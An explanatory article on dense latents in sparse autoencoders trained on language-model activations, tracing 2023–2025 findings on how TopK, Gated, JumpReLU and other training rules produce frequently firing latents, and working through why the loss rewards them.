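# Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

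## Sparse autoencoders and how often their latents fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning that a person can name, such as "text in Arabic script". Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Most latents are active, or "fire", on a tiny fraction of the text, but a small group, called dense latents, fires on more than one token in ten. Dense latents make the SAE's copy of the activity more accurate, but they are often hard to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether they are a by-product of training or a sign that part of what a language model represents is not sparse.

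### Why a sparse code

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The layers also contain neurons, units that each output one number. A vector taken from the residual stream or from the outputs of a layer's neurons is called an activation.

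Reading an activation neuron by neuron works badly because a neuron can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns little from seeing that this neuron is active.

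The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a model can use many more features (properties of the text worth keeping track of) than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. If each feature gets one of these directions, the features interfere with one another, because a feature that is present looks like faint traces of every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. When each feature is rare, few are present at once, so the interference stays small and a nonlinear step can filter most of it out. The superposition hypothesis is that real networks store features this way.

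Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis (a standard method that keeps the directions of greatest variance) would. When the features were present less often, the network stored more than two. In a larger version, with 20 features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in antipodal pairs, with one feature's direction the exact negative of the other's.

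If language models do something similar, the goal is to find the long list of directions and the few that are in use for each token. In general, you can't recover a long list of values from a shorter vector, because too many lists would fit. Knowing that nearly all the values are zero rules out most of those lists, which is why researchers look for a *sparse* code.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

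Take an activation x of n numbers and a dictionary of M latents, with M much larger than n. An SAE has two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first step is the encoder, in which each latent has its own encoder vector, one row of the matrix W_enc. The latent's pre-activation is the dot product of that vector with x, plus a bias. The activation function σ turns the pre-activation into either zero or a positive number, f_i(x), and the latent fires when the number is positive. The second step is the decoder, in which each latent has a decoder vector d_i, one column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum, b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i, and only the latents that fire contribute to the sum.

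Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations (8 billion in Bricken and colleagues' case):

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE could copy its input without disentangling anything (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

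There are two common choices of S. The L0 penalty is the number of latents that fire. This is the quantity that people actually care about, but it is a count, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it where it was and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty is the sum of the values f_i(x). It does have a slope, but it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest case of the resulting bias, in which a single latent ought to take the value 1 and λ is also 1. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half of what is there. This is shrinkage. (The L1 penalty also needs a limit on the length of the decoder vectors. Otherwise training could make every f_i small and every d_i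 long, and the penalty would fall without any gain in sparsity.)

Since 2023, much SAE research has focused on the activation function, partly to avoid shrinkage. Four activation functions come up often in the literature on dense latents.

- A ReLU SAE sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. It trains with the L1 penalty.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, since k fixes the number of active latents directly.
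- A Gated SAE uses one computation to decide whether a latent fires and another to set how strongly, and the L1 penalty falls only on the first.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a positive threshold, passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and outputs zero if it does not. It trains with the L0 penalty.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used the TopK rule to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. The L0 penalty has no usable gradient, so the paper substituted an approximate one in a narrow window around each threshold. It argues for a threshold by considering a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is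 absent. A plain ReLU lets those low values through as false alarms. Lowering the bias removes them but also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves genuine activations unchanged. If the two computations in a Gated SAE share their weights, its encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder, though the training loss is different. The rules also differ in how they penalize a latent that fires often.

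None of these losses directly rewards interpretability. Researchers hope that a sparse code will also be interpretable, but the evidence is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. SAEs are still in use, and a June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as "a valuable tool".

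### Firing frequency and L0

The firing frequency of a latent, or its density, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents that fire per token. (The L0 penalty is the same count for a single token.)

These two quantities are tied together by simple bookkeeping. Picture a table with one row for each token and one column for each latent, and a mark wherever a latent fires. The number of marks divided by the number of rows is L0. Counting the same marks column by column, and again dividing by the number of rows, gives one firing frequency per column. So, writing p_i for the frequency of latent i,

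L0 = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M

This holds exactly, whether or not the latents fire independently of one another.

A dictionary of 131,072 latents, an ordinary size for research on open models, might have an L0 of 60. If all latents fired equally often, each would fire on 60/131,072 of the tokens, or about one in 2,200. If instead 80 of them each fired on 20 percent of tokens, they would account for 80 × 0.2 = 16 of the 60 latents active on an average token. More than a quarter of the active latents would then come from 0.06 percent of the dictionary. The other 130,992 latents would account for the remaining 44, and each would fire, on average, on about one token in 3,000.

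The example is close to measured results. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how often latents fired over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, using SAEs with 131,072 latents that they trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06 percent of the latents, or at most 78, fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. If 78 latents each fired on just over 10 percent of tokens, they would take up nearly eight slots per token on average.

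The sum also limits how many dense latents there can be. With an L0 of 60, no more than 600 latents can fire on over 10 percent of tokens, since 600 × 0.1 = 60. It also shows when dense latents are unavoidable. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-2 small that activates 512 of its 2,048 latents on each token, so its latents must fire on a quarter of all tokens on average, however it is trained. Dense latents are more puzzling in a dictionary of 131,072 with an L0 of 60, where every latent could be rare.

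### The density histogram and the two thresholds

Researchers usually plot firing frequencies in a density histogram, which shows how many latents fall in each frequency range. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because frequencies within one dictionary can differ by a factor of a million.

Bricken and colleagues introduced the plot as a quick check on whether training had gone well. Their latents typically had densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, and many of the histograms had two humps. In one dictionary the humps were near one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost none of the latents in the lower-density hump were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues considered that hump an artefact of training. Almost all the latents in the other hump were interpretable. They named it the "high density cluster", but a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 is far from dense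 in the present sense. In 2023 they were worried about latents that fire very rarely.

Dense latents appear in such a plot as a thin tail at the far right, which is easy to overlook because the histogram counts latents, not firings. The eighty latents in the worked example would be barely visible, though they account for 27 percent of all activity.

The cutoff for the tail is a matter of convention. A June 2024 comparison of SAE types in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread counts latents that fire more than 1 percent of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines "dense" as above 10 percent, and the 2025 workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses the same cutoff for its "high frequency latents." *Jumping Ahead* reports results for both cutoffs.

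The 1 percent threshold catches more of the latents that use up the L0 budget, since a latent that fires on 2 percent of tokens is still more than forty times as active as the average one in the example. But it also includes latents with plain meanings. The word "the" makes up several percent of English text, so a latent that fired on every "the" would cross 1 percent. No English word reaches 10 percent, so a latent above that threshold must be responding to something broader than a word, and latents that resist explanation are more likely to be found there. The choice of threshold can also change a result. In the *Jumping Ahead* measurements, JumpReLU SAEs had more latents above 10 percent than Gated SAEs did. Above 1 percent the numbers were comparable, except among the most accurate SAEs, where the Gated ones had considerably more.

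### Why frequent firing is awkward

To explain a latent, a researcher looks for what the tokens on which it fires have in common. This works well when the latent rarely fires. In Bricken and colleagues' best-known example, Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which one latent fired. It was therefore over 600 times as common among those tokens as in the training data, which is hard to attribute to chance.

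A dense latent cannot produce anything like it. For any property A of a token, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(A | fires) / P(A) = P(fires | A) / P(fires) ≤ 1 / P(fires)

For a latent that fires on a third of all tokens, the right-hand side is 3, so no property can be more than three times as common among its firings as in ordinary text. A description that covers every firing must therefore apply to at least a third of all text, and descriptions that broad tend to be vague. The bound only concerns whether the latent fires, and how strongly it fires may still depend on something specific.

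Automated methods have the same problem. Usually, one language model reads examples on which a latent fires and writes an explanation, and a language model then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on a set of text samples. The automated interpretability score measures how well the predictions match the actual activity. Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute and writes explanations as short token patterns. Their SAE with 512 of 2,048 latents active scored as easy to explain because many of its latents fired extremely densely, and a pattern that matches nearly everything predicts such a latent quite well. So a good score on a dense latent may mean very little, at least when the score considers only whether the latent is on or off. Sun and colleagues, who studied what dense latents do, describe them as challenging to interpret from activation patterns alone.

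Dense latents also fit poorly with the theory of superposition. Superposition works because features are rarely present together, and a feature present on a third of tokens would interfere on all of those tokens with any feature whose direction overlaps its own. In the toy networks, features that were always present did not share directions at all. Elhage and colleagues mostly made all the features in a run equally sparse, so those experiments did not cover a mixture of a few constant features and many thousands of rare ones. Still, a language model might plausibly reserve a few dimensions for information it uses nearly everywhere and pack the rest tightly. The SAE equations do not treat such dimensions separately. Errors there add to the reconstruction term like any others, and apart from the constant b_dec, only latents can reduce them. If the information varies from token to token and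 is nearly always present, some latents will have to fire very often to represent it.

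## 2023 and 2024: better reconstruction brings dense latents

In 2023 the standard SAE was a ReLU network with an L1 penalty, and the people who trained it had little reason to think about dense latents. Their problem was latents that fired too rarely or not at all. Many stopped firing during training, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder vectors of these "dead" latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Others still fired, but so rarely that they were of little use.

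Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work, and Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their paper. More than half of the latents in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder vector, although their decoder vectors differed, and on one input 95 percent of them fired together. The rare latents in a second SAE, trained with a different random seed, had the same encoder direction as those in the first.

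In February 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team proposed an explanation for the rare latents, which have almost all of their encoder weight on a small set of neurons that are weakly active on all text. If a latent has not learned a useful decoder vector, its firing only adds to the loss, so training lowers its activation each time it fires. This removes its weight on neurons outside the weakly active set, and the remaining weight acts as an extra negative bias. On this account, the L1 penalty was killing latents before they had learned to represent anything. So researchers were used to a penalty that was too strong, and the main improvements of 2024 all relaxed it in some way.

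### What shrinkage costs

The L1 penalty also caused shrinkage. For a single latent whose correct value is a, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces every nonzero activation by the same amount, and raising λ to get a sparser code increases that reduction.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their Gated SAE paper. They used a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and falls below 1 when they are systematically too short. Standard SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell further as λ rose.

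One way to fix shrinkage is to train as usual and correct the activations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this as a diagnostic. They fixed a trained SAE's decoder and each token's active latents, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Even after correction, the ReLU SAEs reconstructed less accurately than the TopK ones, so the penalty must also do other damage. It may cause the SAE to select the wrong latents or learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

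### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's team suspected that shrinkage was one reason why their SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than they had hoped. Researchers test this by putting the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and measuring how much worse its predictions become. In the same February 2024 update, Anthropic described an attempt to fix the problem by replacing the L1 penalty on an activation x with

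(A/B) tanh(Bx)

Near zero, this function has slope A, so it pushes a barely active latent towards zero as strongly as an L1 penalty with λ = A would. As x grows, the curve flattens and the penalty approaches A/B. Increasing an already strong activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, so there is almost no pressure on strong activations to shrink.

At a given L0, the tanh SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than L1 SAEs did, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to the tanh SAEs having many more high-frequency latents, the most frequent of which fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. This seems to be when dense latents first became a problem in their own right.

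The team varied A and B over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, but could not get rid of the dense latents. They suggested that L1 might have kept them out by continuing to penalise a latent on the examples where it was strongly active. In the simplest version of that theory, only the total downward pressure on a latent over training matters, so a strong enough tanh penalty should also eliminate the dense latents, but it did not. The team admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of the link between the penalty and dense latents, and they put the tanh penalty aside.

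### Anthropic's comparison of June 2024

Two other methods of avoiding shrinkage, the Gated SAE and the TopK SAE, appeared within months. The Gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the values that determine whether a latent fires, and an additional loss term trains those values to reconstruct the input as well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this removed the length bias and that a Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as a standard one for comparable accuracy.

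After its experience with tanh, Anthropic had reason to ask whether these gains had the same price. In June 2024 Anthropic published a comparison, with a request that readers treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. It confirmed that Gated and TopK SAEs both reconstruct much better than standard ones at the same L0, even though the team had spent less effort on tuning them. It also counted the frequent latents in four SAEs:

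| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1 percent | Latents above 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

With K = 20, the TopK SAE had about half the L0 of the standard SAE but four times as many latents above 1 percent. Raising K from 20 to 50 multiplied L0 by 2.5 and the number of latents above 1 percent by nearly five.

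The Gated result depends on the threshold. Anthropic describes both new types as having more dense latents than the standard SAE, but the Gated SAE had more only at the lower threshold, where it had about fourteen times as many. Above 1 percent it had slightly fewer. A latent that fires on one token in 900 is not dense by either of the commonly used thresholds, so the table gives no evidence that Gated SAEs have a dense-latent problem. The table has only one SAE in each row and no count at 10 percent, so it supports few other conclusions.

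Anthropic then checked whether the latents were interpretable. The team rated 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from no discernible pattern to a clear pattern without exceptions, and found no visible difference between the types of SAE. They also used automated scoring on 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A Gated SAE and the TopK SAE with K = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE that had a much larger reconstruction error.

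A random sample will hardly ever contain a dense latent, so the team also looked directly at the most frequent latents, concentrating on a TopK SAE with K = 20 and 256,000 latents. They saw nothing that worried them at low K, but at K = 100 they saw dozens of latents that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Some of the SAEs with higher K had several latents that fired on between 20 and 50 percent of tokens without any clear explanation.

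The team concluded that dense latents are a common outcome of methods that reduce shrinkage, and that they are pathological when L0 is high. Since the same methods allow a much lower L0 for the same accuracy, the team advised aiming for a lower L0. It also softened its verdict on the tanh penalty, which might not have been as bad as it had looked in February, at least for large and very sparse dictionaries. The advice is reasonable for someone who wants a usable SAE, but it doesn't explain what the dozens of dense latents at K = 100 were doing, or whether what they represented was still present in another form at K = 20.

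### JumpReLU and the price of accuracy

JumpReLU SAEs, which followed soon afterwards, also had dense latents. At a given L0, they reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many high-frequency latents as TopK SAEs or fewer, at every layer and at both frequency thresholds. In the sparsest SAEs of all three types, the share of latents above 10 percent dropped close to zero, which fits Anthropic's observation about low K.

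The counts of latents with frequencies above 1 percent agree less well with Anthropic's. In the June table, the Gated SAE had only eight such latents, far fewer than either TopK SAE. On Gemma, Gated SAEs had as many as JumpReLU SAEs or more. The two teams used different language models and different versions of the Gated training loss, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The number of moderately frequent latents does not seem to be a fixed property of an SAE type. The excess of very frequent latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty to discourage strong activations, seems more robust.

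Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the dense JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest, although their interpretability improved as the SAEs became sparser. They also reported that JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents were about equally interpretable. These findings are compatible because the second is based on randomly chosen latents, so few would be dense and an SAE could do well whatever its dense latents were like. Five people rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs. Even if 0.06 percent of the latents in every SAE had been dense, which is the upper limit for any of them, the expected number of dense latents in the whole sample would have been about 0.25. The automated study used 1,000 latents from each SAE, which would still have included fewer than one dense latent per SAE on average.

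The small share also made dense latents easy to tolerate. A few dozen dense latents in such a large dictionary would hardly bother someone searching it for a particular concept. They matter more to someone trying to account for everything in an activation, since they appear in the explanation of almost every token.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues listed the dense latents as a limitation and expected that a change to the JumpReLU loss could reduce their number. But in a footnote they thought it plausible that Gated SAEs were already close to the best accuracy that any SAE could reach *without* high-frequency latents. If so, removing these latents from a JumpReLU SAE would lower its accuracy towards the Gated level, and part of its apparent advantage would come from a few dozen latents that nobody could explain, rather than from a better training method. They did not test this. In Anthropic's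 comparison, dense latents appeared alongside the gain in accuracy, but if the footnote is right, they may also produce some of that gain.

### What some of them responded to

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had meanwhile trained many TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with different numbers of latents and other variations. When they examined the densest latents in each SAE by hand, they kept finding the same ones.

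The two densest latents were always a pair that tracked position. One was active on about 40 percent of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the context, the stretch of text that the model sees at once. The other was active on about 35 percent and was strongest near the beginning, excluding the first token. The TopK rule seemed to be keeping both from being weakly active on still more tokens. Every token has a position, so a latent that tracks position can usefully fire on a large share of tokens.

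The third densest latent was harder to interpret. It was active on about 30 percent of tokens and responded most strongly to the first token in the context, where its value was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. The contexts in these experiments were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up only 1.6 percent of the data, and about 95 percent of the latent's firings must have been on other tokens. Those firings were much weaker, and Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in them. They guessed that the latent was picking up interference, meaning activations that happened to overlap slightly with the first-token direction.

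A repetition latent was active on about 20 percent of tokens. Its strongest activations came in highly repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and the notation for chess games. A random sample of its activations, by contrast, mostly looked unrelated to repetition or to anything else. (Several of the densest latents also had a near-opposite partner, which Gao and colleagues put down to a failure of optimisation.)

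This contrast between strong and weak activations makes Anthropic's blind ratings harder to interpret. The raters saw each latent's strongest examples and the upper ranges of its activity, but not its weakest activations, because these differ so much between SAE types that they would have revealed the type. A latent like the repetition one could therefore get a good rating even though most of its activations would remain unexplained.

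The two densest latents tracked position in every SAE, which we would not expect if dense latents were accidents of a particular training run. Something in GPT-2's activations must at least favour these latents. But all the SAEs used the TopK rule and the same layer of one small model, so the latents could still reflect how TopK training handles that layer. Position may also be unusually prominent when contexts are only 64 tokens long.

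Gao and colleagues also found that dense latents can dominate an SAE when k, the number of active latents per token, is large. The SAE could learn the k directions of greatest variance and use them all on every token, much as principal component analysis would. This is a bad solution when k is small, but it becomes competitive as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. To check for it, they measured the average firing frequency of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around k = 256 and were pronounced at k = 512, where the reconstruction error barely depended on the size of the dictionary and the latents were noticeably less interpretable. This is a more extreme version of what Anthropic saw at K = 100. It also gives a plausible basis for the advice to keep L0 low, since an SAE with enough active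 latents is under little pressure to learn a sparse code.

### Fewer latents above 1 percent, more above 10 percent

Dense latents also responded to a change that had nothing to do with shrinkage. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, started from the observation that ordinary SAE training treats all reconstruction errors of the same length alike. They found that the effect of an error on the language model's predictions could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude, depending on its direction. Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, keeps the TopK rule but ranks the latents differently. Each latent's score is

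z_i + β z_i |d_i · g|

where z_i is its pre-activation, d_i is its decoder vector and g is the gradient of the language model's loss, which indicates how quickly the loss changes as the activation moves in any direction. The second term therefore estimates how much the model's loss would change if the latent were off. The k latents with the highest scores fire, and they keep their ordinary values z_i.

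On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with L0 fixed at 32, g-SAEs tended to have fewer latents that fired on more than 1 percent of tokens, but more that fired on over 10 percent, than the other SAEs in the comparison, including ordinary TopK ones. Their median latent was also more specific, firing on 0.24 percent of tokens, compared with 0.43 percent for TopK. Neither the median nor a count at 1 percent would have revealed the increase in latents above 10 percent.

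Olmo and colleagues did not investigate the dense latents further. The latents may be dense because a few directions strongly affect GPT-2's predictions on a large share of tokens, and a rule that favours influential latents selects them repeatedly. In that case, their density would come from the model. But the selection rule is also a new training pressure, and it could have created dense latents on its own.

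### The view at the end of 2024

Most SAE researchers seem to have regarded dense latents as a by-product of training. These latents appeared when researchers changed the sparsity penalty or the activation function, became fewer when L0 was low, and made up a tiny part of any large dictionary. Anthropic had concluded that they were harmless in very sparse SAEs, and DeepMind's team hoped to remove them with a better loss. The position latents in GPT-2 did not fit this view well, but they received only a few paragraphs in an appendix.

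The training recipe Anthropic published in January 2025 shows how far the worry about dense latents had receded. It combined JumpReLU with a tanh sparsity penalty, the kind of penalty the team had set aside eleven months earlier because it produced dense latents. The recipe included an extra loss term to rescue latents that fire too rarely, but none aimed specifically at latents that fire too often.

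## Why the training loss rewards a latent that fires often

By the end of 2024, researchers knew which training methods tended to produce dense latents, but they had not settled on an explanation. We can work out much of the answer from the loss function. Training favours a firing that lowers the loss overall, so we can start with how much a single firing takes off the loss and how much it adds.

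### The cost of one firing

Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the decoder vectors of the other active latents, and the activation extends a distance a in its direction. If the latent stays off, the squared error includes a². Firing with the value a removes that part of the error in any SAE, but the downside of firing depends on the sparsity rule.

An L0 penalty adds the same λ to the loss each time a latent fires, however strong the activation, so the latent should fire whenever a² exceeds λ.

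An L1 penalty is proportional to the latent's value. Its coefficient is in different units, so it is written λ₁ here. The penalty shrinks the best value to a − λ₁/2, which leaves a small error. The penalty and this error add up to λ₁a − λ₁²/4, so stronger activations add more to the loss.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but only k latents can fire on each input, so a latent that fires displaces another. If a latent with value 3 displaces one with value 2, the squared error falls by 9 because the first is included and rises by 4 because the second is left out. Displacing a latent therefore raises the squared error by the square of that latent's value.

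| Rule | Charge in the loss | The latent should fire when | Net gain on that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | λ | a² > λ | a² − λ |
| L1 | λ₁ times its value | a > λ₁/2 | (a − λ₁/2)² |
| TopK | none | a > b, the value it displaces | a² − b² |

When a dense latent takes one of the k slots in a TopK autoencoder, it displaces another latent, and how much this worsens the reconstruction varies from token to token. Gao and colleagues noted that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive, so all k slots fill up even on a token with little to represent. On such a token, a dense latent can fire weakly and displace an even weaker one. This may be why some of the dense latents in GPT-2 small had so many weak firings with no visible pattern.

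None of the three costs depends on how often the latent fires on *other* tokens. For JumpReLU SAEs, we can see this in the training gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived how the expected loss changes as a latent's threshold θ rises:

(E[2θ d · (x − x̂) | π = θ] − λ) p(θ)

Here d is the decoder vector, π is the pre-activation, and p(θ) is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold. The first term in the brackets is the accuracy lost when the latent stops firing on a borderline token, and λ is the penalty avoided. For our isolated latent, the first term equals θ², so the threshold settles at θ = √λ, the same rule as in the table. The gradient depends only on tokens near the threshold, so a latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens gets no extra push towards firing less, provided each of its weakest firings improves accuracy by at least λ.

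The L0 penalty in this training method also directly affects only the thresholds. The other parameters, including the encoder and decoder vectors, are trained only on reconstruction error.

### The L0 penalty and the spread of frequencies

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the same point about the whole dictionary. Take a batch of B tokens and let ω_i be the fraction of them on which latent i fires. Averaged over the batch, the L0 penalty is

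(1/B) Σ_x λ‖f(x)‖₀ = λ Σ_i ω_i = λM ω̄

where M is the number of latents and ω̄ is their mean firing frequency. The first step is the bookkeeping that made L0 equal to the sum of the firing frequencies, and the second is the definition of a mean. The penalty is therefore exactly proportional to the mean of the density histogram, and the shape of the histogram makes no difference. One latent that fires on 30 percent of tokens costs 0.3λ per token, as do 300 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent. A dictionary can have a few dense latents and the same penalty as one with none, as long as the remaining latents are slightly rarer.

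Smith and colleagues add that a very similar argument applies to TopK. The latents' firing frequencies in a TopK SAE sum to k however they are distributed, as long as exactly k latents fire on each input.

This only shows that the penalty does not specifically prevent dense latents. To appear, they must also reduce the reconstruction error more than the alternatives do.

Some older sparse autoencoders had a penalty that did depend on how activation was spread across the units. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) describes one that compares each hidden unit's average activation with a target. If the target is 0.2, the penalty is very low for averages near 0.2, grows rapidly on either side, and tends to infinity at 0 and 1. The penalty is convex, so for a given mean across the units, the total is lowest when every unit has the same average. Smith and colleagues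 restored some of this dependence on the spread with a modified JumpReLU penalty that penalizes high firing frequencies more heavily.

It isn't obvious that the spread of the frequencies should matter, and not just their mean. A reader raised this question in a discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that contains DeepMind's argument, and pointed out that the standard penalty is at least related to description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation.

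If anything, description length favours dense latents. Suppose we record which latents fired on each token, using the best possible code and treating the latents as independent. A latent that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens then needs about 11.4 bits per firing, while one that fires on 38 percent needs only about 2.5, because a common event takes fewer bits to record. A penalty based only on description length would therefore penalise each firing of a dense latent less. Objections to dense latents need some other reason, such as the difficulty of explaining them.

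### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. Suppose a language model's activations along some direction follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance 10λ. We can assume a mean of zero because the constant b_dec can absorb any average. Latents cannot take negative values, so the SAE uses two with opposite decoder vectors, one for each side of zero.

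With an L0 penalty, it pays to fire whenever a² > λ. The standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16 times √λ, so this happens whenever the activation is more than 0.316 standard deviations from zero. A Gaussian variable is that far out about 75 percent of the time, so each latent fires on about 38 percent of tokens. Without the pair, the average squared error along this direction would be 10λ. With it:

- The activations that are too small to trigger either latent leave an average error of about 0.08λ per token.
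- The firings cost about 0.75λ per token.
- The net gain is 10λ − 0.08λ − 0.75λ, or about 9.2λ per token.

A rare feature of the kind SAEs are meant to find gives a much smaller average gain. Suppose it is present on 0.1 percent of tokens and has a squared size of 100λ when present, ten times the average squared size along the dense direction. Each firing gains 99λ, but the average gain is only about 0.1λ per token. The dense pair gains about 90 times as much. It uses two dictionary entries instead of one, but using both entries for rare latents like this would gain only about 0.2λ per token.

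The same calculation for other variances gives:

| Variance along the direction | Firing frequency of each latent | Net gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 0.08% | 0.0003λ |
| λ | 16% | 0.48λ |
| 10λ | 38% | 9.2λ |
| 100λ | 46% | 99λ |

Both latents pass the usual 10 percent threshold for density once the variance is above about 0.61λ. At that variance, the pair already gains about 0.2λ per token, as much as two of the rare features. So any direction that varies like this, with variance well above λ, is worth copying densely. This is true even if the direction has no meaning and the language model doesn't use it, because the reconstruction term only measures distance.

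Dense latents may become scarce in very sparse SAEs because researchers lower L0 by raising λ. In the table, a tenfold increase in λ moves our direction from the third row to the second. A hundredfold increase moves it to the first row, where the latents are no longer dense and provide little benefit. Lowering k in a TopK SAE has a similar effect, because a latent then needs a larger activation to be among the k that are kept. This matches what Anthropic saw in its TopK SAEs and what Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw in all three types they compared. However, the direction may still be present in the model's activations after the dense latents have gone, with its variance now counted as reconstruction error.

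One latent could represent the direction instead of two if training added a large constant to its value, so that it was always positive, and subtracted the same constant through b_dec. That latent would fire on every token and gain 10λ − λ = 9λ. The pair gains slightly more, because neither of its latents fires when the activation is near zero. Gao and colleagues attributed the near-opposite partners they found to a failure of optimisation, but in this example the pair is the better solution.

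High variance alone does not guarantee a dense latent. A direction could also have a variance of 10λ because of a single feature that is present on 0.1 percent of tokens with a squared size of 10,000λ. The best latent for that direction would be rare. For dense latents to pay off, the variance has to be spread over many tokens, and the other latents must not already account for it. (The gradient above contains x − x̂, the error that remains after *all* the active latents have made their contributions.)

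These conditions may help explain a result from Sun and colleagues, who found that an antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The other latents had little of their length in the top components, even in the first five combined. If variance were all that mattered, the next few components should also have had dense latents.

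### What the L1 penalty changes

Setting λ₁ = 2√λ makes the two penalties comparable, because an isolated latent then starts to fire at the same point under both. Under the L1 penalty, the pair in the example still fires on the same 75 percent of tokens, but its net gain falls from 9.2λ to about 5.9λ, a loss of 36 percent. The rare latent loses only 18 percent of its gain. The L1 penalty therefore reduces the dense pair's advantage over the rare latent, but the pair's net gain is still about 70 times as large.

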